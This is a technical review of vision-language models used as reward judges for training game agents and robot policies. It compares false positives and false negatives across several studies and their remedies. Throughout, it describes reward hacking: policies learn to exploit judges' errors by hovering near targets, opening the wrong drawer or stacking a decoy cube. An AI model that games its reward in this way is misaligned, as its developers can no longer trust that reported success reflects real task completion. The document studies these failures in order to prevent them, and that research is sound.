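Huang and colleagues had found similar problems in 2024 with rewards based on CLIP similarity. They trained agents in three games: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about escaping from a series of rooms; Minigrid, in which the agent must touch objects in a given order; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. Each game had a list of written instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder". One reward model, Pixl2R, compared the current instruction with the latest frame, and another, ELLM-, compared it with a stretch of recent frames. The agents also received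 the game's own reward for reaching the goal.

In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to take a key and leave. A map showed that agents collected rewards across much of the room, even for falling off cliffs. Averaged over the three games, Pixl2R's agents scored 49% below agents that received only a bonus for exploring, and ELLM-'s agents scored 41% below. Both also scored lower in every game than agents with no extra reward of any kind, although the difference was tiny for ELLM- in Montezuma's Revenge.

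False positives explain only part of these deficits. Minigrid accounts for much of the average, and there the models also often missed real successes, perhaps because its abstract shapes look nothing like photographs. In Crafter, the instructions give a fixed plan for mining a diamond but include no advice on what to do when a zombie attacks, so an agent could do badly even if the judge made no mistakes.

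The errors of the Crafter reward models were hard to foresee from tests on recorded play, because when the models accepted a match between a held-out recording and an instruction, they were right about 98% of the time. But when Huang and colleagues reversed recordings, added "do not" to instructions, changed the order of events or cut recordings short, the similarity scores wrongly stayed high, even though the training data had included altered pairs of this kind as negative examples.

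### The argument from pessimism

*RoboReward* argues informally that false positives might do more harm than false negatives because over-rewarded failures reinforce the wrong behaviour, while under-rewarded successes weaken the signal. In a more formal argument, Huang and colleagues treat the judge's reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of $V^*(s)$, the future reward available from state $s$ under the best possible policy. A false positive makes $h$ too high, because the agent seems closer to its goal than it is, and a false negative makes it too low.

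They call the estimate pessimistic if looking one step ahead never gives a lower figure:

$$\max_a\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]\Big)\ \ge\ h(s)$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the true reward for action $a$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. An existing theorem limits how far the estimate can hold back the trained policy. The limit is proportional to

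$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big).$$

The first sum follows the best policy $\pi^*$ and grows when $h$ is too low, while the second follows the policy in training, $\pi$, and grows when $h$ is too high. $\tilde V^*$ is the best achievable value when the estimate is part of the reward, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is smaller when the agent relies more on the estimate.

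If the estimate is pessimistic, the second sum can't be positive, so only the first remains. A single overestimate can break this condition. The policy in training also chooses which states it visits, so it may learn to visit overestimated states, but not underestimated ones, and increase the second sum further.

This attraction is the convincing part of the argument. The formal result is weaker because it compares upper bounds on the loss, not the losses themselves. Huang and colleagues derive no explicit bound for overestimates, but the lack of a bound doesn't prove that overestimates cause a larger loss. False negatives also increase the first sum.

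False negatives can break the pessimism condition. Suppose a corridor leads from A to B and then to the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the true values are 0.9 at A and 1 at B. If the judge's estimate is correct at A but misses the agent's progress at B, then $h(A)=0.9$ and $h(B)=0$. A one-step lookahead from A gives 0, which is less than $h(A)$, so the estimate isn't pessimistic even though it never exceeds the true value.

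### Were the two errors matched?

To compare the errors directly, Huang and colleagues built artificial reward models from the game's internal data. One version removed the reward from $x$% of the subgoals. The other kept all the correct rewards and added a single reward of 0.1 at locations covering $x$% of the map. The false positives lowered the final score more than the missing rewards did.

But $x$ measures different things in the two versions. In a game with 100 subgoals worth 1 point each and 10,000 locations, setting $x=10$ removes 10 points of correct reward in the first version and adds up to 100 points of false reward in the second. With only 500 locations, the second would add at most 5 points. The experiment shows that scattered small rewards can do a lot of damage, but not that a false positive is worse than a false negative of the same size and frequency.

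A second experiment covered three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The learning score is the area under the reward curve, so an agent that learns sooner scores higher.

| Rewards added to the game's own | Reached the goal | Learning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 0.287 |
| Exploration bonus | 100% | 0.550 |
| Exploration bonus and perfect judge | 100% | 0.608 |
| Exploration bonus and judge that also rewards being near a target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
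| Exploration bonus and judge that ignores the order of instructions | 16.7% | 0.051 |

Huang and colleagues treat training with only the exploration bonus as equivalent to using a judge that misses every success. On that reading, missing every success is much better than making either kind of false positive error. The judge that ignored the order of the instructions was especially damaging. Agents trained with it kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, walking to the door, without first fetching the key they needed to open it.

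The first two rows show that false negatives were harmless only because the agent had another way to learn. Without an exploration bonus, a judge that misses every success is equivalent to no judge, and the agent never reached the goal. A perfect judge raised its success rate to 100%. Rad and colleagues matched the two errors more carefully in their Python experiments by holding $J$ constant, and found a much smaller difference. The errors in those experiments were random, however, so a policy couldn't learn to seek out the false positives.

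### Paying once and discounting frequent rewards

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI (binary mutual information), accepts more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives. The original reward models paid out a little at every step until the total for an instruction reached a cap, and then moved on to the next instruction. Many weak matches could therefore add up to a completed instruction. BiMI pays once per instruction, and only if the similarity score passes a threshold:

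$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\,p(l\mid\tau)\ge\hat q\,]-p(l),\ 0\big)$$

Here $p(l\mid\tau)$ is the similarity between instruction $l$ and the recent play $\tau$, and $\hat q$ is the threshold. The discount $p(l)$ is the share of time steps in the previous training round at which the similarity passed the threshold. An instruction that passed 5% of the time gives a reward of 0.95, while one that passed 60% of the time, probably because the model matches it to almost any play, gives 0.40.

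The threshold comes from the scores of a set of correct matches and should accept at least 90% of them. The published pseudocode appears to set it incorrectly, at the 90th percentile of those scores, which would reject about 90% of the correct matches. The models' reported acceptance rates of 95 to 98% suggest that the experiments used a much lower threshold.

| Rewards added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
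|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI improved Pixl2R's scores by an average of 67%, but nearly all of that came from Minigrid, where the score tripled. The gain in Montezuma's Revenge was within the variation between runs, although the agents now received very little reward for falling off cliffs. The score fell in Crafter, where an agent has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive and the discount reduces the reward for instructions the agent should carry out often. Without the discount, giving a single reward for exceeding the threshold raised the Crafter score to 10.7.

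A more demanding test compares the exploration bonus alone with the bonus plus the repaired judge. Adding the judge clearly helped in Montezuma's Revenge, raising the score from 0.174 to 0.267. It made almost no difference in Minigrid, and in Crafter the agent did much better without it. The results for ELLM- follow the same pattern.

### Generative judges

CLIP similarity is an unusually bad case because it gives almost any behaviour a positive score. A generative judge can output exactly 0, so it should give fewer small false rewards, but when it does make a mistake, it often gives the maximum score.

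*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared several such judges on 40 tasks, most of them simulated. The agents started with random actions, and their only reward was the judge's estimate of progress. They reached 50% success on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on 5 with Gemini 3 Pro. In most of the failures, the success perceived by the judge was high but true success was low. The researchers reviewed recordings by hand and found that hallucinated success was the main error in 42% of GPT-5's cases and 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's. For example, the judges mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a nearby gripper for a grasp.

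The researchers' own judge, SOLE-R1, reached 50% success on 24 tasks, and hallucinated success made up only 9% of its errors. It failed mostly by missing brief contacts or giving cautious scores when an object wasn't clearly visible. On those tasks the reward stayed low and flat, and the agents learned little. False negatives are a serious problem when the judge is the only source of reward. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of hallucinated success and false negatives, since SOLE-R1 had also trained on more than a million examples of reasoning about robot videos.

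In one variation on SOLE-R1, Schroeder and colleagues left real failed attempts out of the judge's training data. Reward hacking increased substantially because the judge gave too much credit to states that only looked close to the goal. Demo2Reward also relies only on successful demonstrations, so its instructions may have the same weakness.

### Tasks where success is common

A rising success rate doesn't prove that false positives are under control. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and counted how often it opened the upper one instead. They used two judges built for robot videos, Robometer and RoboReward-8B.

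| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's own measure | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Success began at 17.2% and wrong-drawer failures at 14.1%. Robometer distinguished successes from failures well overall, because most failures achieved very little and scored low. It hardly distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one, giving average scores of 0.64 for the right drawer and 0.61 for the wrong one. When the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer still scored attempts that opened the middle one higher. It may have detected that a drawer opened without connecting it to the drawer named in the instruction, which may not be perceptual hallucination in the strict sense.

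The exponential tilting described earlier predicts this result. Under mild optimisation, a behaviour becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the behaviours it can replace. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored above the overall average of 0.32, so both became more common while other outcomes became rarer. In a second task, the policy had to stack a red cube on a block beside a decoy cube. Before training, Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict that the policy would learn to stack the decoy in one of three arrangements. The rate of decoy stacking rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

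They also found a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the pictures again and has Robometer score the new version. Among the starting policy's attempts, those that opened the wrong drawer then scored 0.19 on average, compared with 0.27 for all attempts. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9.

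Suppose instead that success is common, with 90% of attempts opening the right drawer, 5% opening the wrong one and 5% doing neither. With Robometer's scores, the average over all attempts is about 0.62, slightly above the 0.61 for the wrong drawer, so by the same rule wrong-drawer failures would stop growing. False positives would then be fairly harmless, and false negatives could matter just as much.

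That holds only if real successes score higher than the misread failure. In a second drawer layout, with a different starting policy, Robometer gave the wrong drawer an average score of 0.70 and the right one 0.63. With those scores, training would keep favoring the wrong drawer over the right one, however often the policy succeeded. In two runs where GRPO chose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise for the policy, wrong-drawer failures did come to dominate, and true success fell.

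False negatives can cause the same reversal, as in the constructed example of tilting, because they lower the average score of real successes. Removing false positives in a way that adds false negatives, as Demo2Reward and BiMI do, is therefore safe only if no remaining failure is consistently misread as success. On NutAssembly-Square, the judge accepted 6.7% of finished clips when given the rewritten instruction, so a failure that it accepted 10% of the time would receive more reward on average than success.

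## Trials on real robots

Attempts on a physical robot are slow, and a person has to confirm each success. *RoboReward* combines a large benchmark of recorded attempts with a few training runs on a robot arm.

### A benchmark of recorded attempts

The benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot. The judge receives an instruction and a recording and scores the final state from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no relevant change, 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement, and 5 means it met every requirement. The researchers tested 22 models as judges, including two they had trained themselves. They compared the models by mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the correct one. If all five scores were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2.

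| Judge | Error, all sources | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |

RoboReward-8B and RoboReward-4B are the two Qwen3-VL models after training on about 45,000 examples. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model designed for robotics.

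The RoboArena column is probably a better guide than the overall error to how a judge would work as a reward model. RoboArena's recordings show policies succeeding and failing on their own, with scores from people. The other recordings began as successful demonstrations, from which the researchers made artificial failures. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 recordings, but the overall error weights its 23 sources equally, so those 1,000 count no more than the 19 from the smallest source. Training lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's error by 0.23 overall but by only 0.08 on RoboArena.

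GPT-5 mini's second place should also be treated with some caution, because the researchers used this model to plan and check the artificial failures and discarded those whose scores it rejected. One person then checked each test example with GPT-5 mini's explanation on the screen. GPT-5 mini also did better than GPT-5 on RoboArena, so its role in preparing the test examples probably doesn't explain its whole lead over GPT-5.

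### Failures made from successful videos

Collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which can't teach a judge what failure looks like. The researchers created examples of failure from these demonstrations in two ways.

One method keeps the video and changes the instruction. GPT-5 mini describes the recording and plans new commands that the recorded actions would fulfil only partly or not at all. A small language model writes one command for each score from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini checks the set. For example, if a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the recording shows partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and none on "clean the pot on the stove".

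The other way is to keep the instruction and cut the video off before the robot reaches the goal. GPT-5 mini also checks the scores of these clips.

All these recordings show a competent robot, so none of the artificial failures contains a slipped grasp or a dropped object. The labels also depend on GPT-5 mini's reading of the video. People checked only the test set, so if GPT-5 mini misread a recording twice, the mistake could become a training label.

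The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter judge with and without these examples. All three trained versions also learned from RoboArena and from the original demonstrations.

| Training | Error, all sources | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| No artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| Changed instructions only | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Changed instructions and cut endings | 0.845 | 0.806 |

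Without artificial failures, training made the judge worse overall. Every demonstration in that training set had a score of 5, so the judge could learn to give high scores to anything that looked like those recordings. The artificial failures removed this shortcut. But they made almost no difference on RoboArena, and the other test recordings contain failures made by the same method. The comparison therefore doesn't show that artificial failures help a judge recognise the failures real robots produce.

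A rival model provides better evidence for that. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on a million recordings, including many real failures. They also trained it on parts of successful videos played backwards, so that the robot seemed to undo its progress. On recordings from scenes outside the training data, successes scored 0.32 higher than failures on average. When the researchers left out the reversed videos, the gap shrank to 0.15.

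### What Gemini reported seeing

*RoboReward* also examines three recordings that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had scored inaccurately. The model was asked to describe each video in detail, which helps show whether it had misread the video or had understood it but scored it wrongly.

| What happened | Gemini's score | Gemini's description |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed | 5 | The fingers closed around the handle and the arm dragged the box |
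| The robot pulled the drawer open | 2 | The gripper stopped in front of the handle, ready to grasp it |
| The robot held a toy monkey above a towel | 5 | The gripper lowered the toy and placed it on the towel |

The first and third descriptions are perceptual hallucinations in the strict sense, while the second omits the event that mattered. All three are accurate about the objects on the table, including a can labelled "Green Beans". The mistakes are about contact and movement, and the researchers attribute them to the model filling in a typical story of a robot at work.

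The request for a description didn't mention the task, so the instruction can't have suggested the invented events. The judge therefore more likely misperceived the scene than correctly detected the toy hovering and counted that as close enough.

But a description written afterwards isn't a record of how the model reached its score. In the drawer example, the description doesn't quite match the score, since dragging the whole box would not pull the drawer out. The monkey example may also be less clear than it seems, since the researchers call the toy "obviously hovering" in one place and the final frame ambiguous in another. They chose the three recordings to illustrate errors, so these examples don't show how often Gemini hallucinates.

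### Training on a robot arm

The researchers then used the judges to train policies on a WidowX arm, a small research robot. The two tasks were to put the toy monkey on the towel and to pull the drawer open. The training method left the original policy unchanged and learned which random noise to feed it, since different noise leads to different movements. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so a run contained at least 86 attempts.

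They tested each policy 20 times. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals based on those 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% (0–25%) | 10% (1–32%) |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% (1–32%) | 45% (23–68%) |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% (27–73%) | 80% (56–94%) |
| Person | 75% (51–91%) | 90% (68–99%) |

RoboReward-8B was probably a better reward model than Gemini. If the two were equally good, a gap as large as the one on the monkey task would occur in about 1 in 70 experiments, and one as large as the gap on the drawer task in about 1 in 20. These trials can't establish how close RoboReward came to human rewards, because its 25-point deficit against them on the monkey task could arise by chance about 1 time in 5.

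Even these calculations are too optimistic, because they account only for chance variation in the 20 test trials. The results of reinforcement learning on the same task can also vary between training runs, and the published results don't show by how much.

Gemini's improvement on the drawer, from 10% to 45%, is substantial and unlikely to be chance, though the paper describes it as minimal. A judge that sometimes reports a successful grasp that didn't happen can evidently still help train a robot. The researchers suggest that false rewards explain part of the gap to human rewards. They don't report how many false rewards each judge gave during training, so the trials can't show how much of the gap came from hallucination.

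### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

RoboReward-8B beat Gemini both on the benchmark and on the robot, and the researchers take this as support for the benchmark. With only two models compared, the benchmark and robot rankings would match half the time by chance.

They also fine-tuned another model, Qwen2.5-VL, to score progress on three simulated tasks, and saved copies at different stages of training. They then trained policies with each copy and with the original model. The correlation between a model's scoring accuracy and the final success of its policy was 0.83.

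The correlation is strong, but it comes from a favourable comparison. A half-trained copy of a judge is likely to be worse than the finished one in every respect, while a developer usually has to choose between finished judges that make different kinds of mistakes. The correlation also combines three tasks, so if one task is harder for both the judge and the policy, it will strengthen the correlation even if the judge's accuracy makes no difference within any task.

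Average error can also hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts, of which 60 are successes that deserve a 5 and 40 are failures that deserve a 2. One judge gives every success a 4 and scores the failures correctly. Another scores the successes correctly but gives 20 of the failures a 5. Both have an average error of 0.6. A policy can still learn well from the first judge, because every success outscores every failure, but the second judge rewards half the failures as highly as the successes.

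Luo and colleagues similarly found in their drawer simulations that how well Robometer distinguished successes from wrong-drawer failures at the start barely predicted how much those failures would grow (correlation 0.10). How far the wrong-drawer failures scored above the average attempt was a better predictor (correlation 0.80).

### Graded scores or a yes-or-no verdict

*RoboReward* uses a five-point scale because of another experiment in the same simulator. The researchers trained one judge to predict success or failure, one to predict progress as any number from 0 to 1, and one to predict progress on a five-point scale. Policies trained with either kind of progress score learned almost as fast as policies trained with the simulator's true success-or-failure verdict, while those trained with the learned success-or-failure judge did much worse.

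The true yes-or-no reward worked well, so the problem must have been the judge's errors, not the lack of intermediate scores. A judge that scores a near miss as 5 instead of 4 is off by a quarter of the scale, while a yes-or-no judge that accepts it gives the full reward instead of none. Graded scores also let a policy learn from near misses, which helps when successes are rare. But the simulator supplied exact progress labels for training the judges, and real robots have no such source.

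The main argument against graded rewards is that they can reward a robot for almost finishing. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, give the example of a robot that learns to hover near its target instead of putting the object down. If a judge gives 0.9 points for every step the robot holds a toy near the target, 50 steps earn 45 points, while placing the toy at once may end the attempt with a single point. Schroeder and colleagues list this kind of partial credit, in which a robot gets a moderate score for being close to or lined up with the goal, as one of three errors that recurred in all the judges they reviewed.

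Scoring each attempt only once, at the end, as *RoboReward* does, largely avoids this, because a hovering toy earns 4 and a placed toy earns 5. But Gemini gave the hovering toy monkey a 5, so the robot would earn no more by letting go.

Xu and colleagues use a different remedy, an established method called potential-based reward shaping. It rewards changes in progress instead of progress itself:

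$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is a yes-or-no reward for finishing the task, $\phi(s_t)$ is the estimated progress in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, a robot that stays at an estimated progress of 0.9 gains 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 at every step. A theorem guarantees that the added terms don't change which policy is best, even if the progress estimates are wrong.

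Xu and colleagues say that this eliminates reward hacking by construction, which is true only if $r_t$ is correct. If $r_t$ comes from a success detector that accepts a hovering toy, the theorem implies that shaping preserves that mistake too. Shaping makes errors in the progress estimate much less dangerous, but training still needs a reliable way to tell whether the robot finished.

Guo and colleagues chose a strict yes-or-no verdict for *VLAW*, in which the policy imitates accepted attempts. They used a Franka arm for five kinds of task, such as stacking blocks, opening a book and drawing a circle. In each of two rounds, the robot made 50 real attempts at each kind of task, and the researchers labelled them. A video model then generated 500 imagined attempts at each kind, and the judge filtered these with the 0.8 threshold described earlier.

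Raising the threshold above a plain yes can only remove acceptances, so it reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Gumbsch and colleagues made the same tradeoff with Demo2Reward, as did Huang and colleagues with BiMI. It is a good tradeoff here because the video model can easily replace any successes that the judge rejects.

Guo and colleagues report that the threshold greatly reduced false positives in their 40 hand-labelled attempts. But only 18 of those attempts were failures, and even a judge that rejected all 18 could still wrongly accept about 15% of failures in a larger sample.

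The policy's success rate rose from 46.0% to 86.8% over 250 trials, compared with 75.2% for a policy that imitated only the successful real attempts. The imagined attempts that the judge selected therefore helped on balance. Guo and colleagues didn't train a policy on attempts selected by the plain yes-or-no answer, so it isn't clear how much the threshold contributed.

Even a judge that interprets imagined attempts correctly can be misled when the video itself is false, and a stricter judge wouldn't help. When the video model had trained only on expert demonstrations, it showed success in 11 of 20 cases where the same movements had failed on the real robot. After it trained on the robot's own attempts, including failures, that fell to 1 of 20.

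A strict verdict thus suits a system that can generate many attempts and discard most of them. It is riskier for a policy like the one for the monkey task, whose starting success rate would give only about 4 successes in 86 attempts. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found supporting evidence in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods that also tested 27 judges on 1,117 recordings of real robots. The best judges' final scores were good enough to rank and filter whole attempts, but their moment-by-moment scores followed the course of the movement more closely than the state of the task.

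### False positives in later reward models

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues compared two reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-4B, on a Franka arm that had to take a bowl out of a crowded dish rack. At every step, the robot received −1 plus the reward model's progress score, so a robot that stayed at a score of 0.9 lost 0.1 per step until it finished. The reward model's output also determined when the task counted as finished.

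| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Policy's success, bowl task | Policy's success, two-stage task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 6 | 45 | 55% | 20% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% | 70% |

Both policies started at 20% on each task. The counts in the middle columns come from training on the bowl task and cover only accepted attempts. Of RoboReward's acceptances, 88% were wrong, but its false positive rate can't be calculated without the rejected attempts. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot moved the wrong object, although its training included changed instructions meant to prevent this.

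The policy trained with RoboReward still improved from 20% to 55% on the bowl task. It finished 30 points below the policy trained with Robometer, but with 20 trials per policy, that gap could be chance. The difference is much clearer on the two-stage task, in which the robot had to put corn in a pot and then add the lid. RoboReward often scored the first stage as complete when the corn had landed beside the pot. The system then moved on to the lid, so the policy never learned to do the first stage properly.

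The test was somewhat unfair to RoboReward, whose developers designed it to score complete attempts. In this test, a single score of 5 could end an attempt early. If a judge checked each attempt 30 times, with an independent 2% chance of wrongly reporting success at each check, it would accept 45% of failed attempts. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also used the smaller of the two RoboReward models.

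Robometer's perfect record didn't carry over to another task. In drawer simulations by Luo and colleagues, its success test accepted 89% of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer and only 73% of those that opened the right one. Luo and colleagues then tested simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row of this table.

| Reward used in simulation | Right drawer opened | Wrong-drawer failures |
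|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's own measure | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled with Robometer's reward. The 14.2-point gap between Robometer and the simulator's measure has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the harmful habit very probably transferred to the physical robot. The differences in success among the three trained policies could easily be due to chance.

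Luo and colleagues also had Robometer score the videos of the untrained policy on the real arm. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts. A developer who labelled 120 videos could have seen this warning before training. The repair in the last row is harder to use outside a simulator because a program can't re-render a real scene.

A judge's false positive rate therefore depends heavily on the task and on which failures the policy produces. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) shows how much the setting matters even for the newest models. Chen measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected.

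| Judge | Familiar type of robot (268 attempts) | Unseen labs (459 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Robometer-4B | 67.7% | 59.8% |

The "familiar" robot is the one in RoboJev's training data. In the unseen labs, a balanced accuracy of 78.2% means the false positive and false negative rates add up to about 44%. In the notation of Rad and colleagues, $J$ falls from 0.90 on the familiar robot to 0.56 in these labs. RoboJev's probabilities there were often too low, which suggests it rejected many real successes. Its robot training didn't help there, since the model RoboJev started from scored 79.4%.

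The ranking is only approximate. RoboJev received ten frames and any final views from other cameras, while the GPT and Claude models received four frames from one camera. Robometer received the whole video, but Chen used a fixed cut-off of 0.5 that may not suit it. Robometer ranked attempts in the unseen labs much better than its balanced accuracy suggests. Chen hasn't yet trained a policy with RoboJev, so its value as a reward model is unknown.

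*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines how rewording an instruction can also change a judge's score for the same recording. Some recordings don't show the outcome. Of 200 public robot videos that a person labelled for Chen, 65 were too unclear to call a success or a failure. A reliable judge would decline to score such videos, but none of the 27 judges that Liang, Lin and colleagues tested signalled when the view needed to judge the outcome was missing.

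## Trials of judges that check what they see

Stricter thresholds, ArtifactReward's rewritten question and Perception-Judge's training all change how a judge uses a picture, but give it no new information about the picture. Other methods add evidence, such as a caption, a known answer, an object detector's list or the judge's own reply to a narrower question. These methods help to the extent that the added evidence and the judge's first assessment are wrong about different things.

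### Captions and known answers

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a model called LLaVA-RLHF. Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers and decided first which one contained fewer false statements about the image, and only then which was more helpful. The researchers trained a reward model with a scalar head on these choices, but it sometimes failed to detect the policy's hallucinations.

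To help the reward model catch hallucinations, Sun and colleagues gave it text along with the picture. It received five captions for each photograph from COCO, and three written explanations of the answer for each question in one quiz set. It had this text both in training and when it scored the policy, which received only the picture and the question. If the policy mentions a surfboard and none of the five captions does, the reward model can lower the score. Sun and colleagues also added penalties for length and for wrong answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

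| Training of the 7-billion-parameter policy | General quality (LLaVA-Bench) | Truthfulness (MMHal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| With captions, known answers and length penalty | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF made the answers more appealing but no more truthful. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning to write longer answers. The augmented reward improved truthfulness after training, but the two setups differ in three ways, and the length penalty alone might account for much of the gain. MMHal-Bench is also a small test.

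One example meant to show the method's success is doubtful. The trained model's answer to a question about where a photograph was taken was George Bush Intercontinental Airport, and it included the claim that a sign gave the airport's name. The reference answer mentions only a sign welcoming people to Houston, Texas. Captions are a weak check on such details because they cover what a person found worth mentioning. Like the keyword evidence checks used with Qwen3-VL, they may not support a true remark about something small.

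### One claim at a time

A long answer may contain one false statement among ten true ones. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the judge's task easier by splitting it up. The policy writes several answers to the same question. A language model breaks each answer into single factual claims and turns each into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The judge answers each question from the picture. An answer's score is minus the number of claims for which the judge gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". The policy then learns by DPO to prefer the higher-scoring answer in a pair.

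To test the effect of splitting answers, Yu and colleagues had the same judge, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, score whole answers instead. They also tried a smaller judge and GPT-4V's ratings from *VLFeedback*. The last column gives the share of Object HalBench descriptions in which LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned an absent object after training on each set of labels.

| Source of the labels | People agreed with the label | Descriptions with an absent object |
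|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 54.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4V's ratings | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| OmniLMM-12B, single claims | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, single claims | 96.7% | 20.6% |

The judge's labels were almost useless for training when it scored whole answers, but very good when the same model checked one claim at a time against the same pictures. Poor perception was therefore evidently not the main problem. The agreement figures are inflated because they count a pair as correct whenever people rated the two answers equally good, but the last column doesn't depend on those figures or on any AI judge.

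The gain also persisted in a longer run of four rounds, in which the policy wrote new answers and the judge scored them. This gave the policy some opportunity to exploit the judge's errors. The share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image fell to 10.5%. People who checked 146 answers found hallucinations in 44.5% of them, down from 67.1% before training. The rate for the judge's own answers was 53.4%, so the policy was probably at least as truthful as the judge by the end.

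In the same human check, 72.6% of answers from the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF contained a hallucination. That rate is higher than the untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B's, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to measure the effect of the captions.

Counting rejected claims could let a policy improve its score by saying less, because an answer with two safe claims beats one with nine true claims and one false one. Yu and colleagues limited this by dropping pairs until preferred and rejected answers differed in length by less than a word on average. They also tried scoring the share of claims rejected, which would remove the advantage of saying less, but the plain count agreed better with human judgments.

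Another experiment supports the earlier finding that reward models pick up on style. Yu and colleagues replaced the preferred answers in their pairs with answers that people had corrected by hand. Although these should have been more accurate, the share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. When both answers come from the same policy, they share a style, so the policy has to learn from the content.

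### Object detectors as vision experts

A judge can also borrow from a program built for a single visual task. In *VL-GENRM*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025) use an object detector to clean the data from which a judge learns. A weak vision-language model writes answers that are supposed to be wrong. A program extracts the objects each answer mentions, $O(Y)$, and the detector lists the objects it finds in the image, $O^*(I)$. If

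$$O(Y)\not\subseteq O^*(I),$$

meaning that the answer mentions at least one object the detector didn't find, the answer stays in the data as a hallucination. A stronger vision-language model reviews the remaining answers with the detector's list in front of it. If one turns out to be correct, the program replaces it with a false answer, made by changing two objects in a good one.

For example, a photograph might show a dog beside a park bench, with a tennis ball in the grass. The weak model writes, "A dog sits beside a bench, and a bicycle leans against it." The detector finds only the dog and the bench. Because the answer also mentions a bicycle, the rule correctly labels it a hallucination, and the judge learns to reject it.

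Now suppose the weak model writes, "A dog sits beside a bench, with a ball in the grass." This is true, but the ball is small and the detector misses it again, so the rule labels this answer a hallucination too. The stronger model reviews only answers that pass the object check, so it never reviews this one, and the judge learns to reject a true answer. As a reward model, the judge would produce false negatives for small objects, and a policy could learn to leave those objects out of its answers.

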